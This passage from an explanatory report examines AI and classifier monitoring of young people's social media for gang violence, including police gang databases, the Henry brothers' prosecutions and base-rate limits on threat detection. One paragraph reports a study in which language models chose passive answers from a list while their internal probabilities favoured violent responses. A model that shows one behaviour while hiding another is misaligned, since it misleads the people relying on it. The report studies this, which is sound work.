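The young people had not agreed to take part, either. The social workers on Blandfort and colleagues' team asked users for consent, but nobody replied, and the study went ahead with public posts. Many users were included because of whom they talked to, which is also how police chart a gang's associates. SAFELab had better intentions and stricter rules than a gang unit, but teenagers in the network had no more say over whether they were included.

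The group also became more distant from government over time. When the Vice interviewer suggested that police might use the algorithm to act on crimes that had not happened yet, Patton answered that they were already trying to identify high-risk people, and proposed looking more closely at the language to check whether it was really violent. In 2016 Patton, McKeown and their co-authors wrote that they intended to provide their tools to "government and community organizations" working to reduce gang violence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, paid for part of Chang and colleagues' work. The project therefore had support from institutions far outside social work, though the funding is not evidence that the military used the classifier or planned to.

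By 2018 the group opposed sharing its work with the police, but it continued to advise on police practice. In a 2021 policy brief, Anguiano, Darkwa and Patton recommended that community members help interpret posts before police begin surveillance or act offline. This would bring local knowledge into police monitoring, whereas Frey and colleagues had wanted to keep their data and methods out of it.

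### A tool that stayed in the laboratory

Chang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they were far along in planning an application that would let Chicago's outreach workers scan large numbers of posts quickly. There is no public record that outreach workers ever used it. Nearly seven years after Barnes's death, Patton said in Verizon's *Using AI and the human eye to spot social media posts* that the group had wanted to intervene in real time but had held back "because of the ethics", and that it was "creating conversations" rather than deploying.

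The strongest version of the social workers' case therefore rests on a system that nobody has tried in the field. The closest current practice is outreach workers reading posts themselves. Abt, Magori and colleagues (2026) described this work in *Addressing the Role of Social Media in Catalyzing Community Gun Violence*, after a meeting of nearly 70 outreach workers, young people, police officers and researchers in November 2025. Lorenzo Sanders of Peace for DC in Washington checks the pages of the two most dangerous men in his area every day and also works with people in the neighbourhood. Another organisation trains "Peace Guards" to spot conflicts on gaming platforms such as Roblox and Fortnite.

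These workers have no common standards and little or no training in how to intervene in online disputes as they happen. Abt and his co-authors, who include Patton, recommended early warning systems that use AI to find opportunities for mediation and support. Their conditions included transparency, consent, short data retention and separation from the police. They also noted that few researchers had evaluated AI-supported interventions of any kind.

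Some of the ideas at the meeting would weaken that separation. Several groups wanted a regularly updated guide to slang, emojis and images that both outreach workers and police could use. Kevin O'Connor, a retired assistant commissioner of the New York police, suggested that detectives share parts of their investigations so that "street experts" could handle a dispute instead. That might prevent an arrest, but an outreach worker who arrives with information from a detective may find it hard to persuade people that they won't pass information back to the police.

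Even if the police were not involved, many organisations would struggle to run such a tool. In interviews reported by Vanderbilt University (2023), 37 social service providers across the United States who work with underprivileged young people worried that they lacked the resources and social media data, that they would not have enough context to interpret an alert, and that monitoring would violate trust that takes time to build. A youth worker could lose a teenager's trust after months of building it by revealing that a program has been monitoring the teenager's posts. Asking for consent first would avoid this problem, but SAFELab's attempt suggests that the people most likely to be in danger may be the least likely to answer.

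### Patton changes direction

Patton's doubts grew as police took more interest in the research. At conferences full of law enforcement officials, he found that people wanted to know how to catch criminals and showed little interest in prevention. By 2021 he was warning about the whole field. *Meet Them Where They Are* (Patton, Mathiyazhagan and Landau, 2021) argued that when AI systems wrongly interpret young people's posts as violent, they may create "digital pathways" to prison.

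After moving to Pennsylvania, Patton went further and said that using social media to study and predict violence had been a criminological project and "the wrong direction". He no longer believed that good intentions would outweigh the harm. He argued that researchers looking for threats choose which communities to search and which words to look for, and overlook most of what people are saying. Barnes's network had also expressed love, hope and grief. Patton also gave up the term "internet banging", which he had helped introduce, because it blamed individuals and left out racism, neighbourhood conditions and the platforms' responsibility.

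This criticism applied to the goal as well as the software, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve it. But Patton did not join those who want all such work to stop. He still thought that young people could die because of what they posted, and he looked for a middle way between ignoring the posts and using every available tool to catch people. Children and Screens, a nonprofit that studies digital media and child development, also lists him as a member of an ethics council at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

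Other researchers have also shifted from looking for threats to looking for grief. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, a study of gang territories in Chicago, looked for signs of traumatic grief that could guide services to people who are hard to reach. Its researchers warned that the same methods could cause harm if police used them. That risk remains even when software looks for grief instead of threats, because a map of who is mourning whom can also show who belongs to which group.

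SAFELab now studies how young people of colour cope with grief and violence online, and how digital spaces could promote joy and healing. Patton's team has developed a framework to help engineers design AI that recognises people's strengths. In a study behind the framework, New York students and Black residents of Harlem used an experimental social media platform so researchers could study how they expressed grief, according to Penn's School of Social Policy & Practice. Patton has also worked with teenagers, computer scientists and mental health professionals on JoyNet, a platform that helps young people find and create more supportive content, as he explained in a talk announced in the University of Michigan's *From Principles to Product*. Unlike the people in the Chicago collection, teenagers choose to use JoyNet.

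## The case against automated monitoring

Patton gave up on software that looks for threats, but he still wanted somebody to pay attention to what young people post. Several American civil rights groups want the police, at least, to pay less attention. S.T.O.P., the Legal Defense Fund and the Legal Aid Society are campaigning to abolish New York's gang database, which officers fill partly with information from social media. The Brennan Center's researchers listed the harms of school programs that scan pupils' posts and suggested that the money might do more good elsewhere, but they did not demand a ban.

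Campaigners often treat five separate objections as one. They say that monitoring young people is harmful in itself, that it treats friendship as evidence, that it falls hardest on people the police already watch, that its errors hurt people who cannot contest them, and that it takes money and trust away from better help. Software that made no errors would answer the fourth objection but not most of the others.

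### The harm of being watched

The Brennan Center researchers argued that systematic monitoring of pupils' public posts is much more invasive than a teacher coming across one now and then, which pupils may expect, because it can reveal things they have not chosen to tell the school. Software that searches for sexual content might expose a gay pupil, for instance, and some programs try to infer a pupil's mental health. Accuracy makes this intrusion worse, since a correct guess about a teenager's sexuality or depression reveals more than a wrong one.

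People who know they are being watched may also stop saying lawful things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This is a concern for teenagers, who are still trying out opinions and are watched by adults with power over them. A pupil who knows that the school scans for signs of suicide may not write about feeling suicidal, so the monitoring could hide the signs it is meant to find.

The evidence for this effect among monitored teenagers is thin. A New York Civil Liberties Union commentary by Medha Raman, *How the NYPD's Gang Database Targets Black and Latino Children*, describes three Black men who are suing over the database. They censor their posts and stay away from the housing projects where they grew up, even if that means not visiting relatives. But these men believe that police have already labelled them, so their caution is weak evidence of how monitoring affects a pupil who has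 never been in trouble.

The sociologist Jeffrey Lane spent almost three years as an outreach worker in Harlem. According to The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing*, many of the teenagers he observed switched between public pages and private or anonymous accounts to hide from parents and employers as well as the police. Monitoring may therefore push some conversations out of sight without stopping them.

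### Friends as evidence

According to The Appeal's *We've got one in the sweep*, police commissioner Ray Kelly said that Operation Crew Cut would turn crew members' growing use of social media "against them". Critics object that this approach also uses crew members' social media activity against their friends.

A federal court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) set out how New York's police could add someone to their gang database. One route required two items from a list that included associating with known members, often being at a known gang location, and posting on social media with known members while possessing gang "paraphernalia". Another route, called self-admission, did not require an actual admission, and a post containing certain language, symbols, pictures or colours could be enough, according to the text of the ruling on FindLaw. Police training materials described in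 the lawsuit listed writing "Happy Birthday gang" on a friend's page as a sign of membership.

Raman wrote that updated guidance leaves two routes, self-admission and the word of two "independent and reliable sources", who can both be police officers.

A teenager who lives in a housing project and has cousins there could meet several of the older criteria without doing anything wrong. Software that identified every face and friendship correctly would give a more accurate record of who knows whom, but it still wouldn't show who had committed a crime. Greater accuracy therefore cannot fix the error of inferring criminality from social ties.

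### Asheem and Jelani Henry

The best-known example is that of two brothers from 129th Street in Harlem, whose story Ben Popper told in *How the NYPD is using social media to put Harlem teens behind bars* (The Verge, December 2014). The article relies heavily on the family's account because prosecutors could not legally discuss the younger brother's case.

Asheem Henry was born in June 1991 and Jelani in June 1992. When they were about 13 and 12, they began spending time with the Goodfellas, a crew from their block that offered protection from other crews. They appeared in the crew's rap videos and wore Goodfellas jackets in photographs on MySpace and Facebook.

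In 2008 police arrested Asheem for having an illegal gun that did not work. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. He then stayed out of trouble, finished high school and started university in New Jersey. In November 2011, when he was 20, Manhattan prosecutors charged him and 18 others with conspiracy. Their evidence against him was the old gun case and photographs of him with other Goodfellas, which he said dated from when he was 14 or 15. One showed the boys with their arms around each other at a girl's sixteenth birthday party that his mother had chaperoned.

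Asheem's mother, Alethia, said the judge told him he could face 15 to 30 years. He accepted a plea deal for a sentence of between 16 months and four years. While he was in prison, police matched his DNA to a loaded gun found near the scene of a gang fight, and he took another plea that added six years. As of 2014, he was due for release in 2017.

Asheem admitted obtaining the first gun illegally, but a court had already punished him for that offense, and the photographs helped prosecutors make it part of a conspiracy case. Prosecutors said the Goodfellas hid guns in mailboxes and stoops and carried out shootings, and 13 defendants had pleaded guilty by the summer of 2012, ABC7 reported. But a jury acquitted one of three other defendants completely and convicted the other two, twin brothers, of a single low-level felony each, rejecting most of the charges against them. The twins' lawyers said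 the brothers had grown up with some of the gang's alleged members but had nothing to do with its violence.

Police arrested Jelani in April 2012, five months after the conspiracy charges. He was 19 and had never been convicted of a crime. He faced two counts of attempted murder after someone shot at two men outside a deli two blocks from his home. Police said he matched a witness's description of a tall, light-skinned Black man running away. Two men had fled, and witnesses disagreed about which of them held the gun. One witness picked Jelani out of a lineup, but another did not.

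At his first court hearing, a prosecutor described Jelani as a known member of a violent gang. He and his mother said the prosecutor supported this by citing Goodfellas posts that Jelani had "liked" on Facebook. The judge refused bail and sent him to Rikers Island, the city's jail complex. Prosecutors offered him 20 years if he pleaded guilty, but he refused.

Jelani spent 19 months there, nine of them in solitary confinement after fights with other inmates. New York law is supposed to let a felony defendant out on bail after six months without a trial, but the prosecutor persuaded a judge not to count many of the delays, including a police witness's holiday and days when the prosecutor herself was not ready. Only 83 days of the 19 months counted. Jelani finally got bail in November 2013, after his lawyer filed a speedy-trial motion. The case was dismissed about four months later. The Nation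 attributed the dismissal to the lack of a speedy trial, but Popper reported that the district attorney's office would not give Jelani or his lawyer the document explaining it. By the time the case was dismissed, he faced a new assault charge over a fight in jail.

The evidence doesn't fully support the common account that Jelani, a teenager, was jailed for Facebook likes. Police also had a description and a lineup identification, however shaky, and the claim about the likes comes from his family. If the family is right, the likes mattered because they made him look like a gang member when a judge was deciding whether to release him. In *Police Monitoring Of Social Media Sparks Concerns In Black And Brown Communities*, Patton described this use of posts to NPR as "negative character testimony". There is no sign that software flagged Jelani.

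Jelani's likes were a poor guide to his loyalties. He explained that when someone posted a video of a fight, people would ask why you hadn't liked it. Karen Friedman Agnifilo, then Manhattan's chief assistant district attorney, told Popper that her office might start with hundreds of people around a crew. It then narrowed its focus, she said, to members "who are really a part of the violence" and whose guilt it could prove at trial, though Jelani was never tried.

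Prosecutors in San Diego charged Aaron Harvey with conspiracy over nine shootings, although they accepted that he had not been present. California's gang database listed him partly because of the colour of his clothes in an old social media picture, according to the Independent Institute's *California Golden Fleece Awards* (2025). A state law allowed prosecutors to hold gang members responsible for crimes committed by other members, and they argued that the shootings had improved Harvey's reputation. He spent eight months in jail before the case collapsed for lack of evidence.

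### Who gets watched, and how their posts are read

Patton, the journalist Rose Hackman and four colleagues tried to explain such cases in *Stop and Frisk Online* (2017) with a theory of everyday racism in digital policing. In their theory, ordinary reading habits can produce discrimination even if no officer intends it.

A young person writes a post for friends who know the song, the joke and the people involved. On a public site, strangers who know none of this also see the post, a problem researchers call context collapse. Police without this context interpret the post using stereotypes of young Black men that much of society shares, perhaps without noticing. They mistake a hand sign for a threat and a group of friends for a gang, and young people are punished as a result. Some respond by acting tougher or defying authority, which seems to confirm what the police believed.

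Patton and his co-authors illustrated this by contrasting Jelani Henry with Dylann Roof, the young white man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. Roof had published a racist manifesto online, but police had not been watching him. Patton and his co-authors also discussed the 2014 Harlem raid and the New York police's surveillance of Muslims. They thought online surveillance might last longer than stop-and-frisk because people are less likely to organise against a search they cannot feel.

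The theory is plausible, but the article did not test it. Henry and Roof differed in much more than race. They lived under different police forces, and Henry had links to a crew detectives were already investigating, while Roof acted alone. The account of Henry's arrest also left out the lineup. Nobody counted whose posts officers read, or showed officers similar posts by Black and white teenagers to see whether they judged them differently. The article did cite a finding by Lane and a colleague that social media supplied 46 percent of the evidence in seven Harlem conspiracy indictments, but that figure measures how much prosecutors relied on posts, not how race affected their reading of them. The article recommended more openness and help from communities in interpreting posts, rather than abolition.

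Critics also argue that monitoring can single out some groups even when the software reads posts correctly. Software aimed only at Harlem will find threats only in Harlem. Raman pointed out that New York's gang database leaves out Russian and Albanian criminal organisations and white supremacist groups such as the Proud Boys. The Brennan Center researchers argued that a school program could flag white pupils and pupils of colour at the same rate and still harm pupils of colour more, because schools punish them more often and more severely.

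### Errors that are hard to correct

People can't correct a record they don't know exists. *Guilt by Association*, a S.T.O.P. report by Ratto, Loshkajian and Manis (2023), found that the Legal Aid Society had filed 423 requests by August 2022 for people who wanted to know whether they were in New York's gang database. Police refused every request. The city offered no way to appeal. California did, but only 11 people won removal in one year from a database of more than 100,000. That figure does not show how many had asked.

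Contesting a label can also leave a person worse off than accepting it. Because Jelani Henry refused to plead guilty, he spent months in jail waiting for a trial. An immigrant without legal status can lose protection from deportation because of a gang label, even without a criminal conviction.

Perfect software would remove most, but not all, of this objection. A gang label that was correct when a boy was 15 may be wrong when he is 20, and he needs some way to tell the police that he has left the gang.

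Ratto and colleagues argue that better rules would not be enough. They say that an appeal still makes people clear their own names, and that automatic deletion can leave people labelled for three or five years before it takes effect. Audits catch some mistakes only after they have done harm. Raman adds that a less biased database would still involve police watching people online and in the street.

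### Money and trust

Money that a school spends on scanning is not available for other things, such as a counsellor. This objection would be weaker if the program never made a mistake. Perfect accuracy would not remove the concern about trust, because a teenager may stop confiding in adults even after a correct alert. When Portland, Oregon, abolished its gang database, policymakers decided that the hostility it caused among Black and Latino residents outweighed any benefit, according to Ratto and colleagues.

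### What would protect the victims?

The main counterargument, made by police leaders, is that ending surveillance would leave victims in the same communities unprotected. In court, the city argued that the plaintiffs could not deny that gangs exist and that police have reason to list real members, according to Law360's *NYPD Urges Dismissal Of Racial Bias Suit Over Gang List*. Some people who try to keep teenagers out of prison partly agree. Chris Watler of the Harlem Community Justice Center told Popper that a child posing online with a gun raises "a legitimate public safety concern".

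Critics answer that police surveillance is not the only way to protect these young people. Raman wants the city to pay for community violence intervention and places for young people to go. Two parents had also seen the danger without any software. Alethia Henry had begged the local police to intervene in the neighbourhood's conflicts well before they arrested either of her sons. "We asked for help, and we got an indictment instead," she said. Taylonn Murphy used almost the same words after the Harlem raid.

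Police could also still act on posts that people report to them. In *U.S. police struggle to uncover threats on social media* (2014), a Los Angeles police commander told Reuters that most of what his department received came that way. Friends are often better than strangers at telling a threat from a joke, although the Brennan Center researchers warned that pressing pupils to report each other can damage their trust in one another.

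Ratto and colleagues go too far when they write that New York's database has had no known public benefit. Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan linked gang takedowns to a fall in lethal violence, which is at least indirect evidence of a benefit. The critics' answer is strongest when a parent or friend knows about a feud and can reach someone able to calm it, and weakest when a threat appears only online and nobody reports it. Outreach workers now look for such threats by reading posts themselves, so a ban on all monitoring would also restrict the people critics want to fund, whereas abolishing the police database would not.

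## Do posts predict violence well enough to act on?

Police officers and outreach workers disagree about who should read young people's posts, but both assume that posts give useful warning of violence. That assumption combines three claims. The first is that online disputes sometimes come before violence, which case studies and fieldwork support well. The second is that software can find aggressive posts, which it did poorly in 2018 and does much better now. The third is that someone who writes an aggressive post is likely to hurt somebody, for which there is very little evidence.

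### Disputes that leave the screen

Mourning online can start a new fight. When Gakirah Barnes, the Chicago teenager at the centre of the Columbia collection, grieved on Twitter, a rival tried to bait her into entering his territory, which would have given him a reason to attack her crew. According to The Trace (2017), rivals commonly insult the dead, and the mourners then feel obliged to strike back. Friends and relatives join in, and nobody can physically pull the two sides apart.

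Lane and Stuart (2022), in *How Social Media Use Mitigates Urban Violence*, followed a feud between two Chicago gang factions, CBE and GHB. It began when GHB allied itself with one of CBE's enemies. Within days, GHB members were mocking CBE's dead friends on Twitter. CBE members answered online, and twice attacked GHB members they ran into in public. Then cousins, girlfriends and neighbours complained on Twitter that the feud was pointless. A rapper from GHB tweeted at a rapper from CBE, suggesting they end the feud and record a song together. They never made the song, but the attacks and insults stopped.

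Researchers disagree about whether posts cause such violence. Some argue that people feel safer behind a screen and so escalate more readily. Others think social media lets young men earn a violent reputation without fighting. In the CBE feud, the alliance came before the insults, so the posts may have reflected a conflict already under way. Whether posts cause violence matters less for a warning system, because they can help predict a fight they did not cause.

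A bigger problem is that anyone who looks back from a fight will usually find hostile posts, but will not see all the similar posts that were not followed by a fight. In 2020, Stuart and two co-authors wrote in *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* that no research had yet determined the precise association between aggressive posts and offline violence.

### From grief to aggression

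In a 2018 study of grief and aggression, Patton and colleagues statistically tested part of the sequence using 2,256 tweets from 235 people in Barnes's network. Coders had labelled each tweet as loss, aggression or other.

The researchers first shuffled the order of the tweets 1,000 times and compared the results with the real order. Aggressive tweets followed aggressive tweets, and loss tweets followed loss tweets, more often than expected by chance. But people did not switch between loss and aggression from one tweet to the next more often than expected by chance.

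The evidence that grief leads to aggression came from a regression that predicted how many aggressive tweets a person would post on a given day from the number of loss tweets on each of the previous four days. It allowed for some people being more aggressive than others. A loss tweet was followed by 13 percent more aggressive tweets the next day (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 23) and 21 percent more the day after that (12 to 30). The researchers found no effect on the third or fourth day.

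These relative increases are small in absolute terms. Someone who normally posts 0.10 aggressive tweets a day, or one every ten days, would be expected to post about 0.12 a day at the peak. Only 25 of the 235 people ever went from posting about loss to posting aggressively, and they all belonged to one network in one city, so a few feuds could have produced much of the pattern.

The outcome was also another tweet, and the study did not record whether anyone fought or fired a gun. This is a serious limitation for the police, who would need a study that linked posts to later assaults. It has little bearing on the grief counselling that Patton and colleagues proposed offering during the two-day window, since a mourner may need help whether or not violence would have followed.

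### Threats in place of fights

The sociologist Forrest Stuart, who ran an after-school violence prevention programme on Chicago's South Side, recruited 60 young men from five gang factions to study what became of online threats. For two years he spent 20 to 50 hours a week with them and asked them to go through each day's posts with him, according to Stanford News' *Gang-associated youth avoid violence by acting tough online, Stanford sociologist finds* (2019). He concluded that most online challenges never led to violence offline.

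Some threats were attempts to avoid a fight. Tevin, who was 20, borrowed a large pistol to pose for several pictures, then posted them over a week so that rivals would think he still had it. Junior, who was on probation, posted aggressively about a rival gang to ward off attacks while he tried to "get right". Court staff took the posts as a sign that he wanted to fight, and the court lengthened his probation.

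In *Code of the Tweet*, Stuart (2019) distinguished three ways young men challenged a rival's reputation for toughness. In "cross referencing", they found photographs that contradicted his image and posted them, often with a funny caption. In "calling bluffs", they dared him to attempt something like a drive-by shooting and publicised his failure to do it. In "catching lacking", they confronted him when he was away from his gang, perhaps at work or with his family, and filmed themselves insulting or hurting him.

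Catching lacking was the most likely of the three to lead to further violence. Stuart argues this is because the target needs more evidence to refute it, and a film of a beating is hard to answer with another photograph. But by the time the film appears, the first confrontation has already happened, so the post can help predict only revenge. A classifier may count both a joke at a rival's expense and a film of an assault as aggression, though they carry very different risks.

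The Nation reported that most of the teenagers Jeffrey Lane knew from his fieldwork in Harlem were near the violence only because they shared a neighbourhood with the people involved. A teenager who writes about a shooting in detail may therefore be a bystander.

This research has limits too. Young men might play down their violence to someone who runs a prevention programme. Even if most challenges stay online, the police would have good reason to worry if one in fifty ended in a shooting. Both projects had ended by 2019, and young people have moved more of their conversations into private messages, which public scans and outreach workers can't easily access.

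### How often the 2018 alerts were right

The best classifier that Chang and colleagues tested had 38.3 percent precision and 46.4 percent recall on aggression. Of the 4,936 posts in their collection, 329 were aggressive, so at those rates the classifier would raise about 153 correct alerts and 246 wrong ones, and miss 176 aggressive posts. It would wrongly flag about 5.3 percent of the posts that were not aggressive.

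The classifier was much better at recognising loss, with a precision of 78.8 percent and a recall of 73.2 percent. One reason is that a person angry about a friend's death may use the same swear words and devil emoji as a person making a threat. The tool was therefore better suited to finding people in mourning than people who might attack someone.

Almost 7 percent of the posts in this collection were aggressive, a high share because the researchers had built it around a gang member and her contacts. Violent language is much rarer elsewhere. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) had people label the violent posts, mostly threats, among 30,000 from three places. The share was 1.56 percent on Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with the American right, 0.73 percent on a forum for "incels", and 0.12 percent on Reddit's political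 forums. None of these is a teenage network, and the definition was narrower than Columbia's "aggression", but 0.5 percent is a reasonable guess for the share of violent posts in a broad scan.

At that rate, 100,000 posts would include 500 aggressive ones. The 2018 classifier would find about 232 of them and wrongly flag about 5,300 other posts, so only 4 percent of its alerts would be right. A classifier that found 90 percent of aggressive posts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce 450 correct alerts and 995 wrong ones, so 31 percent of its alerts would be right. Both calculations assume that the software works as well on new posts as it did in testing, which is optimistic.

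### What newer models change

Language models have become much better since 2018. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, trained three small open models to separate 915 threatening texts from up to 10,000 harmless ones. In the hardest tests, the best models reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 90 percent, while no older method scored above about 60 percent.

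Judging by its detailed scores, Llama-2, one of these models, caught 82 of 95 threats in one test and wrongly flagged 6 of 997 harmless texts. The table applies those error rates to 100,000 posts, alongside the two earlier examples.

| Classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right alerts (0.5% aggressive) | Wrong alerts (0.5% aggressive) | Precision (0.5% aggressive) | Precision (0.12% aggressive) |
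|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 2018 | 46.4% | 5.3% | 232 | 5,300 | 4% | 1% |
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% | 10% |
| Llama-2, 2025 test | 86% | 0.6% | 432 | 599 | 42% | 15% |

The Llama-2 row is a rough guide. Six errors are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the texts came from a hate speech collection and a corpus of written threats, not from teenagers arguing with each other. Llama-2 is also several generations old, and current models are far more capable, so they may well make fewer mistakes.

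Software can achieve good precision even when threats are rare, but only if its false-alarm rate is very low. For at least half of its alerts to be right, the share of harmless posts it flags can be no higher than about the share of all posts that are real threats. If 0.5 percent of posts are aggressive, software with 90 percent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would reach a precision of 82 percent. On a network like Reddit's political forums, where such posts are rarer, its precision would be about 52 percent.

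A large language model does not guarantee such results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 224 articles from university newspapers, 19 of which reported an antisemitic incident. The model found 10 of the 19 and wrongly flagged 27 other articles, so 27 percent of its flags were correct, even though the researchers chose this set-up because it had done best at a related task. The test used newspaper articles rather than threats, but false alarms outnumbered correct flags for the same reason.

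Test results can hide this problem. Chen and colleagues tested a simple classifier on equal numbers of violent and harmless posts, and it was right about 74 percent of the time. If it had made errors at the same rate on all 30,000 posts, it would have caught about 180 of the 243 violent ones and flagged about 7,900 harmless ones, so only about 2 percent of the flagged posts would have been violent. The researchers balanced the sample on purpose, to test how well the wording distinguished violent posts from harmless ones, and warned that it did not reflect real conditions.

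Better software also cannot settle what counts as a threat. Chen and colleagues had three people label each post, and they disagreed about 676 posts, including jokes, implied threats and hypothetical statements. That was almost three times the number that a majority judged violent. Under the study's rules, "I am going to kill you" was violent even if the writer lived on the other side of the world and could never reach the target. That rule is sensible for moderating a website, but it makes the labels a poor guide to who could carry out a threat.

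Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, advised community violence programmes not to use language models to detect violence yet. They gave six models ten everyday conflicts and told them to answer as people of various ages and races from different parts of the United States. When the models chose from a list of responses, they always picked the most passive ones. But when the researchers examined the probabilities inside five models, one ranked a violent response highest in 77 percent of cases and another in 13 percent. The models also tended to treat 15-year-olds as less prone to violence than adults, the reverse of what criminologists find. These results are a reason to test a model before relying on it, but they are weak evidence about detection because the models were playing a role and did not classify anyone's posts.

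### From a post to a person

Even software that identified aggressive posts perfectly would not show which writers were going to hurt someone. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) worked out how strong a warning sign has to be when violence is rare. The paper is about the scores American courts use when deciding whether to jail people before trial, but the mathematics applies to any warning sign.

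The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, LR. This is the share of people who show the sign among those who go on to be violent, divided by the share who show it among those who do not. If *π* is the base rate of violence, then:

odds that a flagged person will be violent = LR × *π* / (1 − *π*)

For a flag to be right at least half the time, its likelihood ratio (LR) must be at least (1 − *π*)/*π*, where *π* is the share of people who go on to be violent. That minimum is about 32 if the share is 3 percent and 99 if it is 1 percent. Pollanen estimates that the courts' current tools have likelihood ratios of only about 2 to 6.

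Suppose that one in 100 monitored teenagers will seriously injure someone in the next year, and that those teenagers are five times as likely as the others to post threats. Only about 5 percent of the teenagers who post threats would then seriously injure someone. The real ratio is unknown. Stuart's fieldwork suggests that it may be low, because young men who want to avoid a fight also have reasons to post threats. The Brennan Center researchers thought school shootings were too rare for any method to predict reliably.

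A more capable model could pick up signs that today's tools miss, but it cannot recover information the posts do not contain. Tevin posted his photographs so that viewers would not know the pistol was borrowed. Adjusting the scores to match observed rates of violence does not help either. Pollanen proves that this leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, because it keeps everyone in the same order of risk.

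Heavy policing can make predictions of violence less accurate. People in closely watched neighbourhoods collect more arrests and other recorded "risk factors", including people who will never be violent, so these records become less useful for identifying who will be. In Pollanen's worked example, two populations had the same rate of violence, but flags in the more heavily watched one were correct only a sixth as often. The model is deliberately simple, and the gap would narrow if closer policing also added to the records of people who were dangerous. The same thing could happen online if officers read one neighbourhood's posts far more closely than another's.

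### What an alert can justify

A post that names a target, a time and a place deserves a response regardless of the averages, because someone can check it directly. For vaguer posts, the decision depends on how much harm a wrong alert does compared with the good a right one does. In a broad scan, the 2018 classifier would raise about 23 wrong alerts for each right one, so acting on them would make sense only if each right alert did more than 23 times as much good as each wrong one did harm. With Llama-2's error rates, the figure falls to about 1.4. However, these ratios are for identifying aggressive posts, and the odds that any given writer will hurt someone are much lower. Those odds are far too low to justify an arrest or an entry in a gang database, but they might justify a phone call from someone the teenager trusts.

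Human review can make alerts more accurate if the reviewer knows something that the software does not. In the invented example with 31 percent precision, if a reviewer were ten times as likely to confirm a truly aggressive post as a harmless one, about 82 percent of the confirmed alerts would be right. A reviewer who has only the same screenshot as the software would probably add much less.

Relatives often have this extra knowledge. Lane and Stuart describe Danielle, a 17-year-old in Chicago who watched the accounts of a gang faction because her younger brother, DJ, was getting involved with its rivals. When she saw the faction's members posting photographs from a basketball court where DJ might go to play, she invited him to spend the day with her and her friends, some of whom he had a crush on. She could not know whether anyone would have attacked him, but if she was wrong, he only missed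 a game of basketball.

In Harlem, a street pastor followed more than 1,700 Twitter accounts and parked his car outside parties where rival groups were likely to meet. Many of the teenagers had accepted his requests to follow them. Both he and Danielle depended on young people posting where others could see. Lane and Stuart warn that when detectives and prosecutors use the same posts, young people may stop writing such posts.

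## Do models and outsiders misread dialect and context?

Danielle could judge the danger to her brother because she knew the people and the basketball court in the photographs. Detectives, school contractors and software usually lack this knowledge. Critics of monitoring say these outsiders will mistake slang, grief and music for threats, and that young Black and Latino people will suffer for it. Most research on software supports the critics, but the research on human readers is more mixed. In one direct comparison, outsiders saw far less aggression than people from the community did.

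### Four readers, 1,851 posts

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, had four people label the same 1,851 tweets that contained images, all from Gakirah Barnes's wider network in Chicago. Two were local domain experts: a Black man in his early twenties and a Black woman in her late twenties who was an outreach worker. The other two were social work students, one Black and one white, who had trained in the area's geography, gang rivalries and slang. The researchers let the experts decide what counted as aggression, because they wanted to learn how people from the community would define it.

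| Reader | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The four broadly agreed about loss and drugs. On aggression, the students and the experts disagreed on 19 percent of the posts, and in about 95 percent of those cases the experts saw aggression where the students did not. The students also agreed with each other less than the experts did. Their aggression labels had a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the experts, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

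Hand gestures explain much of the difference. They appeared in 572 of the images, and the two groups disagreed about roughly 42 percent of those posts. The experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. Neither student was significantly more likely to label a post aggressive when it showed a gesture, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

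The experts also recognised things the students could not. One picture showed a handmade card of the kind people send from prison, which made the post about loss. Another showed a drawing of several faces, which the experts recognised as local rappers who had died violently. The students sometimes misunderstood "asl", a phonetic spelling of "as hell". They also read too much into some images. When the groups disagreed about a picture of a joint, it was nearly always the students who had labelled the post as substance use.

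Patton and his co-authors suggested that the experts might label more posts as aggressive because missing a real threat could get someone they knew killed. The students might have labelled fewer to avoid stereotyping young people of colour. Neither explanation means the experts were right about every post. They worked fast, admitted to choosing some labels by mistake, and disagreed with each other about aggression in 13 percent of posts. An insulting gang sign is also much less serious than a plan to shoot someone.

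The study gives little reassurance about police monitoring because it included no police officers. The students had discussed the ethics of the work and wanted to help the people they were reading about. A detective looking for gang members has different aims and may make the opposite mistake.

Insiders also make distinctions that a single label for aggression hides. In 2014 researchers interviewed 40 Black and Latino young men in Chicago, aged 14 to 24, half of whom said they were current or former gang members. The interviewers asked them to interpret 15 tweets by a well-known gang member who had died that April, and 32 of them completed the full interview. Their answers fell into four groups:

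- Venting expressed feelings or complained about living conditions, and threatened nobody.
- Dissing humiliated someone in front of an audience.
- Calling out happened when other users goaded the insulted person into responding with a threat or an attack.
- Imminent danger meant that the writer seemed serious about committing violence.

An outreach worker might respond to each of these differently. When others are calling someone out, for instance, the target of the insult may need a phone call more than its author does. But the writer of the 15 tweets was dead, so nobody could ask which interpretations were correct.

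### Drill music and the police

Song lyrics in the Chicago posts regularly caused confusion. Frey and colleagues concluded that without the experts' knowledge of local music, the team would have labelled many quoted lyrics as aggression.

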